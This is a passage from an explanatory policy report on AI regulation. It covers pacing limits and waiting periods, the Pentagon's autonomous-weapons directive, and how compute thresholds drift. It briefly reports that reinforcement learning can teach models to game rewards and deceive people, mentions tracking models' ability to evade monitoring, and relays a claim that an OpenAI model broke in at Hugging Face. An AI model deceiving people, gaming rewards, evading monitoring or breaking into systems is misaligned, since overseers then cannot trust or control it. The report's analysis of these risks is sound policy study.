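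An auditor who read the training code would probably notice either trick. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear whether a company is cheating, such as when it switches to an unusual tokenizer or a training objective other than predicting the next token. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case. The objection is strongest against a rule that lets companies measure themselves, and The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Kaplan's reply, however, raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies.

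Kaplan also fears that a limit on pre-training would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained this way can learn to get its reward in ways its developer didn't intend, including by deceiving people.

How much this matters depends on how well reinforcement learning can replace better pre-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* argues that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. A model may have to write thousands of tokens to receive one score, whereas pre-training gives it feedback on every token. But inefficient training may be good enough for a company with a lot of spare computation. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pre-trained models could already become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, and could then build smarter systems despite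 the limit. That is a good reason to limit the capability of finished models as well, but a weaker reason to leave pre-training unlimited, since companies already have strong incentives to do as much reinforcement learning as they find useful.

A limit would also leave companies free to discover better training methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. If OpenAI kept its loss fixed for a year while its researchers continued at the recent pace, the loss could fall by 0.156 in a single step when the limit was lifted. Thieves could steal the unused methods and apply them immediately. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pre-training methods too, though they support the proposal even without this.

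Kaplan recommends tracking several things together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Limits on the speed of progress

Lawmakers could also limit how fast capabilities grow without deciding how capable AI may become. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require such limits. If a limit held the annual fall in loss to 0.022, the rate in 2022–2025, people would have almost three years to prepare for whatever happens as loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70.

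The government would have to decide whose progress to limit. If the limit applied to each company separately, a company that was behind could never catch up with a leader that improved at the permitted rate. If it applied only to the best model in the world, a company that was behind could make a large jump with no time for anyone to study the result.

A limit on inputs avoids measuring capability. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computation that companies use to make AI more capable. Companies would have a reason to relabel that work, so the simplest robust definition counts everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some activities, including narrowly defined safety work, so that companies can spend their remaining computation on them, but in doubtful cases would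 rather count work that doesn't speed up progress than miss work that does.

Progress can continue under a limit on compute. If better algorithms tripled what a company got from each operation, its effective compute would triple even if it used no more processors. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who, for this reason, considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. He considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

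The wait is the same length however capable the model is, so nobody has to predict the level at which AI becomes dangerous. It also slows development proportionally more when progress is faster. If a company needed each model to build the next, a 60-day wait would lengthen a one-year cycle by about a sixth but would double a 60-day cycle.

However, companies don't have to stop work during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) added the wait to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and both delays are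 much shorter than that. The forecasting model is speculative, but the reason for the short delays is simple and would apply in many others.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait before internal use hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days even if all research stopped during each one. However, testing during a wait could reveal a dangerous model that the company would otherwise have put to work immediately.

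### Deciding which models are much stronger

Anthropic's commitment covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", which leaves open how large an advance counts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model to complete its safety-testing period. A developer would give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the new version and could use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The rule would also set a minimum level of capability so that it didn't cover harmless models.

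The choice of comparison matters because developers improve models in small steps. Suppose a rule requires a wait for any gain of at least 5 points on some capability scale, and a developer makes three successive versions that each gain 4 points. If the rule compared each version with the one before, none would have to wait. But the second version has gained 8 points over the last model to complete its wait, so it has to wait.

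Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a scale of this kind. It uses item response theory, a method that also lets examiners compare students who took different tests, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's use of the index, explains. In a common form of the method, a model with capability *C* gets an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* of

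score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical program finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results, so not every model has to take every test.

Suppose *a* is 0.1 and two models have capabilities of 127 and 149. On a benchmark of difficulty 130, they would score about 43 and 87 percent. On one of difficulty 90, they would score about 98 and 99.7 percent, and a few badly written questions could hide the difference. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks as models improve.

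Epoch AI estimated that the best models gained 16.6 points a year, so a 5-point threshold would represent about three and a half months of progress. Measurement error could easily affect whether a model appears to meet a threshold that small. If each model's score had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points, a model with a true gain of 3 points would appear to reach the threshold about a quarter of the time, and a model with a true gain of 7 would appear to fall short equally often.

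Regulators would also need everyone to use the same version of the index. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and added many private benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, from the same set of notes, warns that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Epoch AI's own scores would be more independent, but a waiting period for internal use has to begin before the public can test the model, so someone outside the company would need early access to it.

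A single score can also hide the improvement that matters most. If the score were a simple average of ten fields, a model that gained 30 points in AI research and nothing elsewhere would rise by only 3 points, too little to reach a 5-point threshold. Amodei's wait is meant to slow AI research by AI, so a direct measure of how much a model speeds up that research would suit it better. Such a measure may be hard to keep accurate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

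## Levels of autonomy in weapons directives

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, avoids most of these measurement problems because it sorts weapons by how much a person still decides once the weapon is active, rather than by performance. Senior officials must normally give approval twice for a weapon that selects its own targets, but this requirement doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks only targets selected by a person.

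The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, no other country had published a policy this detailed. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive change and revised it in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the revision in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update since 2012.

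### The three categories

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies some requirements to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must go through realistic testing and keep their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the attack or get more instructions from an operator before continuing.

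The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. A commander who sends a weapon to an area containing only enemy radars may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody approves the attack on each radar.

The extra senior review depends on the weapon's category. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them, determine when to fire and steer toward them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the final target groups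 on their screens, but each drone could then adjust its course, identify and prioritize targets, and detonate even after losing its radio link.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly do this where jamming has cut off radio contact.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon, so it selects its own targets, but an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon does not attack unless an operator selects a target.

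The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends heavily on what counts as a specific group of targets. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but the set of all tanks of a particular model does not. A drone programmed to destroy any tank of that model it finds is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model.

### Three weapons in the flowchart

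The directive includes a flowchart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. Three examples show how it works.

The first is an early version of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that flies around until its operator picks a target, then crashes into it. The operator mostly flew it by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. The second is a hypothetical gun on a crewed warship, which fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it. The third is a hypothetical Pentagon version of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and destroys them.

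| Question in the flowchart | Switchblade 600 | Ship's gun | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it meant only for semi-autonomous use? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it defend crewed platforms or installations against urgent or mass attacks, under supervision and against materiel only? | | Yes | No |
| Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, under supervision and against materiel only? | | | No |
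| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel? | | | No |
| **Senior review?** | No | No | Yes |

The ship's gun is exempt although it selects its own targets. A crew under attack by a dozen missiles may not have time to approve each shot, and even Human Rights Watch says an exception of this kind may be legitimate. The exemption covers only materiel, or equipment, so the gun would need senior review if the navy added a mode for shooting at people.

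The Harpy doesn't qualify for any exemption, because it searches for targets and destroys them. Three officials would have to approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would check that the design allowed enough human judgment, limited attacks to the intended time and area, and accounted for risks to anything that wasn't a target. They would also check the plans for testing.

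Before the military put the weapon into use, three officials would decide again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the research under secretary. This time they would need test evidence, including evidence that engineers could quickly reprogram the weapon if it did something unintended. A later version would need both approvals again if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings differed substantially from those already approved.

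Formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology and reviewed a preliminary design. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The armed services can therefore learn a lot about an autonomous weapon before any senior official has to approve it.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. Under the earlier version of the directive, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The waiver clause in the 2023 version no longer mentions legal reviews, but the directive separately requires the armed services to conduct them. The general duties to test weapons and allow for human judgment also remain. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

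The flowchart doesn't apply to some weapons, such as mines and cyber weapons, because the directive excludes them. Mines are excluded even though a mine explodes without any further decision by the person who laid it. If the military let a model like Astra choose and attack computer networks by itself, the directive wouldn't apply, however capable the model was.

Weapons with several modes are harder to classify. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but that in 2023 an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. Two physically identical drones could therefore need different approvals if the military intended to use them differently.

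The service that wants a weapon normally makes the first judgment about whether it needs review, since that service is responsible for submitting it. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on the question, but only when a service or agency asks. The directive calls for a written record when a weapon is exempt. Even so, a service that wants to avoid delay has a reason to overstate the operator's role, which may be nominal.

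### Delegation is not ability

The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive's categories mainly reflect the operator's role rather than the sophistication of the technology. They therefore still apply as software improves. A compute threshold from 2012 would be useless today, but a definition based on selecting targets without further intervention by an operator covers the Harpy and the V2U equally well. The Pentagon could write that definition without forecasting how good image recognition would become.

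The disadvantage is that reliability cannot exempt an autonomous weapon from senior review. Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong target twice in 1,000 engagements, while operators of a semi-autonomous weapon select the wrong target 20 times in 1,000. Only the autonomous weapon needs the review, though its reliability may help it pass. The US government argued in 2018 that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. If so, the review could sometimes delay the safer weapon.

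There is still a good reason to give the autonomous weapon more scrutiny, one that average error rates don't capture. If 500 drones share a software fault that makes them mistake school buses for military trucks, they may all do so on the same day. Five hundred human operators also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same one at once, and one of them may notice the problem and warn the others.

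A weapon can also become more capable without changing category. Suppose an update raises a semi-autonomous drone's accuracy in recognizing tanks from 70 to 99 percent. The drone stays in the same category because an operator still selects each target. But the operator may check the software's suggestions much less carefully once it makes one mistake in 100 instead of 30. Engineers have to test the update, but no senior official has to consider how much of the selecting the operator still does.

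SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation that also describe how a person and a machine divide a task. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises constantly. At level 3, the person can stop supervising but must take over on request, and at level 4 the car must be able to reach a safe stop without help, though perhaps only on certain roads or in good weather. At level 5, it can drive anywhere a person could. The levels don't measure how well a car drives, so a level 4 car isn't necessarily safer than a supervised level 2 car. But the higher levels do require some ability, since a car that always needs a person's help in an emergency can't be level 4. By contrast, a weapon that selects targets by itself is autonomous under the Pentagon's definition even if it selects them badly.

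### The record of senior reviews

There is little public evidence that the Pentagon has used the senior review. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. It also cites the Congressional Research Service, which in 2022 knew of no weapon that had gone through the review and explained that the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 policy.

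The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons or already had them. Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no reports that the military had deployed offensive ones, and of no official statement that it hadn't. Congress may know more, because the defense secretary must send its defense committees an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

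The lack of reviews may mean that the policy worked. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, calls the review "incredibly rigorous". A program manager facing two rounds of approval by some of the Pentagon's most senior officials might well decide to keep an operator in charge of selecting targets. The policy would then have prevented hasty development without anyone having to reject a weapon.

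On a less favorable reading, the review did nothing because the exemptions allowed defensive guns and semi-autonomous drones, and the armed services may not have wanted anything else. If so, nobody knows whether the review would stop a bad weapon, since officials have never had to reject one that a service badly wanted.

The 2019 statement fits both readings. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to know whether the services had abandoned or redesigned weapons because of the review. The Altius looks like a case of restraint, because an operator approved each attack even though the weapon could reportedly attack without approval. But Just Security notes that such choices often reflect technical limitations too, and a cautious commander might have wanted an operator anyway.

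The 2023 revision may have made the review easier to use. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts welcomed the new flowchart and working group as clarifications that imposed no major new limits. If confusion about the process had been deterring developers, they should have submitted more weapons for review afterwards.

Demand for autonomous weapons is growing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the group's budget request for fiscal year 2027 is about $54 billion, 240 times as much. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Much of the money may go to semi-autonomous drones, but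 if some of it pays for offensive weapons that select their own targets, the senior review will be seriously tested for the first time.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" as the reason for the yearly review. The Pentagon was already supposed to update or cancel its directives, but only within ten years of publication.

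The memorandum doesn't specify what should change. It aims to speed up the military's use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers, but it also requires systems to be reliable and controllable. The Pentagon could cite it to justify either a shorter review or stricter testing.

The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, there appeared to be no public report of a revised directive, so it isn't clear whether the Pentagon issued one or what it changed. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain its reasons, but the public may not hear about it promptly.

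CSIS wants the update to cover both weapons and the software that directs them. It points to the war between Ukraine and Russia, where a small strike drone can take three to six people to operate, including a pilot, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it has a strong reason to hand more of this work to software. Its Delta system already combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps units coordinate. CSIS expects such software to soon select targets and order attacks without an operator's approval.

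If software selects the targets, the drone that carries the explosive may only follow instructions, and reviewers who examined the drone alone could conclude that it isn't autonomous. CSIS would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent capable of selecting and attacking targets without further human intervention, whether it is part of a munition or software that commands one.

This seems a sensible extension of the existing definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Pentagon lawyers might conclude that the directive already covers such software. But the directive excludes systems that aren't weapon systems, and it takes its definition of a weapon system from a separate military dictionary. It would be safer to state in the directive itself whether such software is covered.

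CSIS's wording would also give more weight to a weapon's capabilities. The directive exempts weapons intended only for semi-autonomous use, but a drone like the Altius might be capable of selecting targets even if its operators never let it. Covering every system with that capability would make the exemption harder to abuse, but it would also require senior review of weapons the military has no intention of using autonomously.

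The proposal could become very broad. CSIS says it would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction, which might include a program that only sorts intelligence reports. Software also changes faster than missiles. If ten targeting systems each had four substantial updates a year, and each update needed approval before development and again before use, senior officials would have to make 80 decisions a year. They would probably start approving updates without much thought or delay urgent fixes. A workable version would need to define more narrowly which software counts as selecting targets and which changes need approval.

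Just Security argues for a smaller update. It accepts the existing categories as basically sound but calls for the Pentagon to explain how they apply to current weapons and to AI agents that plan operations or suggest courses of action to commanders. It also calls for a clearer definition of a specific target group. The directive already meets some of these requests, since it rules out general classes of targets, but Just Security's main example exposes a real gap.

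In that example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area and attack any tanks they find, they may hit tanks that were never part of the formation. The operator selected a specific group, as the directive requires, but the drones can no longer reliably tell which tanks belong to it. A rule could require the drones to get new approval once a group has dispersed or a set time has passed. That would make the line clearer but the drones less useful where jamming blocks their communications.

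The two proposals address different problems, and the Pentagon could adopt both. Defining target groups more precisely wouldn't help if the review didn't cover the software that assigned the targets, and reviewing that software wouldn't settle what to do about scattered tanks.

### How much human judgment is appropriate

Human Rights Watch objects to the general requirement as well as the categories. It says that neither version of the directive explains what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. It also criticizes the 2023 revision for removing references to "control". An official told campaigners that the Pentagon removed them for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment.

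The US government says that the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable up to a point, since a sailor defending a ship from missiles has seconds to act, while an officer planning an attack on a building may have days.

A vague standard normally becomes clearer as courts or regulators apply it and publish their reasons. The Pentagon, however, applies its standard to its own weapons and rarely says anything about the results, so outsiders may have learned nothing about what it means from ten years of use. Publishing even a summary of a few decisions would help, and the Pentagon could leave out the weapons' technical details.

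Congress has considered writing more of the content into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets. It would also write the senior review into law, set up a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

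These requirements are much easier to check than "appropriate" judgment, but they may conflict with one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons, which is to keep fighting when communications fail. An operator can't supervise a drone that is out of contact. The committee generally supported the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, so it presumably didn't mean to rule out all such drones. Someone would still have to decide how much supervision before launch could make up for a lack of it afterwards.

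Human Rights Watch wants bans as well as clearer requirements. It would prohibit weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The directive doesn't prohibit any category of autonomous weapon. Its defensive exemptions don't cover attacks on people, but senior officials can approve a weapon designed for such attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive their review in an emergency.

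### The UN decision to draft rules

Countries have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On November 21, 2026, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting rules, but without a mandate for a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American and Russian opposition. Human Rights Watch had already written in 2023 that the United States opposed negotiating new international law on these weapons and argued for voluntary commitments instead.

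The decision is modest, since the UN had earlier set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a text. Strict bans like those Human Rights Watch proposes are therefore unlikely to survive the negotiations, although countries that want them could agree on a separate treaty.

The negotiators will also need a definition of autonomous weapons, which countries have never agreed on. If they define these weapons by what people delegate, as the Pentagon does, countries will find it hard to check one another's compliance. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant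 to carry out such strikes. An inspector who later examined one of the drones might learn what it could do, but not whether anyone had selected its target. Records like those in the Senate draft could help if other countries had reason to trust them.

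## What happens when forecasts are wrong

The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon has lasted since 2012 because it didn't depend on predicting how good software would become. Most AI rules do depend on predictions, and lawmakers can get these wrong in three ways. They make a timing error if a capability arrives earlier or later than expected, an index error if the index doesn't track capability as they thought it would, and a harm error if the capability does more or less damage than they feared.

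Suppose a law imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations because its drafters expect such models to help amateurs make a pathogen by 2030. If a model with this ability appears in 2027, the regulator may not have hired anyone to examine it. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has the same ability, the law doesn't cover it. If companies that sell synthetic DNA reliably refuse dangerous orders, even a model with the ability may do little harm, and the burden of the duties may outweigh their benefit. The drafters could be right about the date, the amount of compute or the harm, and wrong about the other two.

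### What each rule takes for granted

| Rule | Timing | Index | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The law is in force before dangerous models exist | Compute keeps tracking capability | Models above the line are the ones that can do serious damage |
| Capability test | Evaluators test often enough | Tests keep revealing the ability | The tested ability is what makes the harm likely |
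| Autonomy level | No forecast | No forecast of ability, since the category depends on delegation | An operator who selects targets really does limit mistakes |
| Ban on a use | Lawmakers list the use before it spreads | No index | The use is harmful however good the system is |
| Liability | No forecast | No index | The injurer can pay, and money can make up for the loss |
| Incident reporting | No forecast | No index | Events move slowly enough for a report to help |

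Capability-agnostic rules have no index to get wrong, but their drafters still make assumptions about harm, usually without writing them down. Drafters of liability rules assume that a court can remedy harm afterwards, but a court can't compensate people who have died or recover the part of a loss that exceeds the company's assets.

Liability can weaken as AI improves, even if the law stays the same. A company with $2 billion in assets has a full incentive to prevent an accident that would cost $1 billion. If its later models could cause a $10 billion accident, it would lose at most a fifth of that amount.

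Drafters of a uniform duty also assume that it will suit every system. Brazil's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents in the judiciary seems prompt enough for a program that has invented a legal precedent. It would be slow for an AI agent attacking computer networks, since the attack could be over within an hour. If lawmakers shortened the deadline to an hour, courts would have to rush out reports about minor errors.

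### How a compute threshold drifts

Suppose developers need *C* operations to give a model some capability, and better algorithms and data divide that number by *g* every year. After *t* years they need

*C* / *g*ᵗ

operations. If the legal threshold stays at *C*, models with the capability soon fit underneath it. This is threshold drift. It happens even if nobody is trying to avoid the law, because computation costs money. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, written in the spring of 2024, draws a contrast with American banking law, which puts heavier duties on banks that hold more capital. Banks generally want to grow, whereas AI developers want to get the same result with less compute.

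The best-known recent estimate of *g* comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. Then they looked at families of models that a developer had built with the same methods but different amounts of compute. Within a family, ability *A* rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

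*A* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* describes how much additional compute helps, and *b* describes the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, developers can reach the same ability with exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute. The estimates were 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, so

*g* = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶/6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, three years later. The requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months, so lawmakers who set a threshold with a tenfold safety margin would lose that margin in the same time.

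The sixfold figure is very uncertain. It depends on three families of Meta's Llama models, which give fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold yearly gains when analyzed separately, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. An older estimate is much lower, at about 1.7-fold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months.

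| Yearly gain *g* | Basis | Time for a tenfold fall | What a 10²⁶ capability takes after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 53 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 | Llama 2 family | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | Average of three Llama families | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 20 | Llama 3.1 family | 9 months | 1.3 × 10²² |

Even the slowest of these would take a capability well below a fixed American threshold within three years, though not below the EU's.

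A single value of *g* is also a simplification. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method makes training 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. The formula may understate the compute a small developer needs to copy a frontier model. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so the compute needed to give useful help with a pathogen could fall at a different rate.

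Missed cases are most likely to come from unusually efficient developers. When Ho and colleagues measured progress among the models with the best algorithms rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to about ninefold a year.

Cheaper hardware adds to the drift when it is measured in money. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware improved 11-fold over the period they studied. This multiplies with the 44-fold gain in algorithms, so someone who benefited fully from both could have trained the same classifier for about 1/480 of the original cost.

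### Effective compute

Effective compute corrects for this drift by counting what a training run would have required with older methods. If *F* is the actual number of operations and *t* is the number of years since some base year, then

effective compute = *F* × *g*ᵗ.

If the yearly gain is sixfold, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026 has an effective compute of about 1.1 × 10²⁸ in 2023 terms. Its training used half as many operations as the American threshold, but developers with 2023 methods would have needed more than 100 times the threshold to match it. Regulators can read *F* from a developer's records but can only estimate *g*. If the gain were fourfold, the same model's effective compute would be 3.2 × 10²⁷, less than a third as much.

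Testing schedules depend on the same estimate. Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If actual compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold a year and quadruples in about five months. The six-month interval that Anthropic later adopted would then be slightly too long by the original standard. Anyone who sets a calendar interval in a safety policy is implicitly forecasting the speed of progress.

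### Frontier models under the American threshold

The clearest evidence so far that a fixed threshold can miss advanced models came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that these models included some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic later clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning, so the company didn't get under 10²⁶ by leaving out the later stages of training.

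The disclosure covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably did use more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws and must have a safety framework, but it wouldn't have to produce model reports for its capable models below the threshold. A company whose best model stayed below 10²⁶ would have no obligations under these laws.

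IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that relying only on the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs had left an OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. If he is right, the threshold has already missed a model that did real damage.

Kaplan's figures don't confirm the sixfold estimate. Grok 3 crossed 10²⁶ operations in February 2025. At a sixfold yearly gain, developers could have matched a model that had just crossed that threshold then with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations by December 2026. Anthropic has said only that most of its models were below 10²⁶, which would also be true with a much slower gain. To calculate *g*, outsiders would need the actual operation totals for models of equal ability.

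The disclosure weakens the argument that a federal threshold of 10²⁵ would be a hundred times too low. Most of this year's Claude models exceeded it by less than a factor of ten, if at all. Anthropic has recommended the lower threshold since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He can't see his competitors' figures, but the logic is sound. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold stops covering the most efficient developers' models first, and those developers may also have some of the most capable models.

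International agreements could have the same problem. backslashN describes Plan A, a proposal for countries to publish their advances in algorithms. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to make dangerous use of them. At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 H100 processors for about 11 months, which inspectors might well notice. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, after two years 1,000 processors could produce an equally capable model in about three months.

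Nesov is less pessimistic, because the answer depends on how much compute the truly dangerous capabilities need. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that this year's new methods make training three times as efficient. Training an equivalent model would then still take 10²⁶ operations, and more powerful models would take more. That gives inspectors some time, but each further improvement in methods would reduce it.

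### Too many models above the line

A fixed threshold can also cover far more models than its drafters intended. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. They expect the number of new models above each fixed threshold to grow every year, because developers will have more and cheaper compute.

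They also considered a relative threshold, which moves with the most advanced systems. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that such a threshold would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

If a full assessment costs $2 million, assessing all the models above 10²⁵ would cost between $206 million and $612 million. A regulator that hired only enough staff for the low end could receive three times as many files as they could read. Sacks's warning that a threshold of 10²⁵ would "eventually" affect most of Silicon Valley is an exaggerated version of this concern.

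Whether these cases are needless depends on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. If models become dangerous at the level of ability that training with 10²⁵ operations produced in 2024, nearly every model above the threshold in 2028 deserves attention, and so do many below it. If only much more capable models are dangerous, most of the 103 to 306 models are harmless. A regulator therefore can't tell from the count alone whether the threshold is too low.

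A small count could also be misleading. If other developers start using compute as sparingly as Anthropic, fewer models will cross 10²⁶ than Kumar and Manning expected. The regulator would have less work, but only because it was missing more of the capable models.

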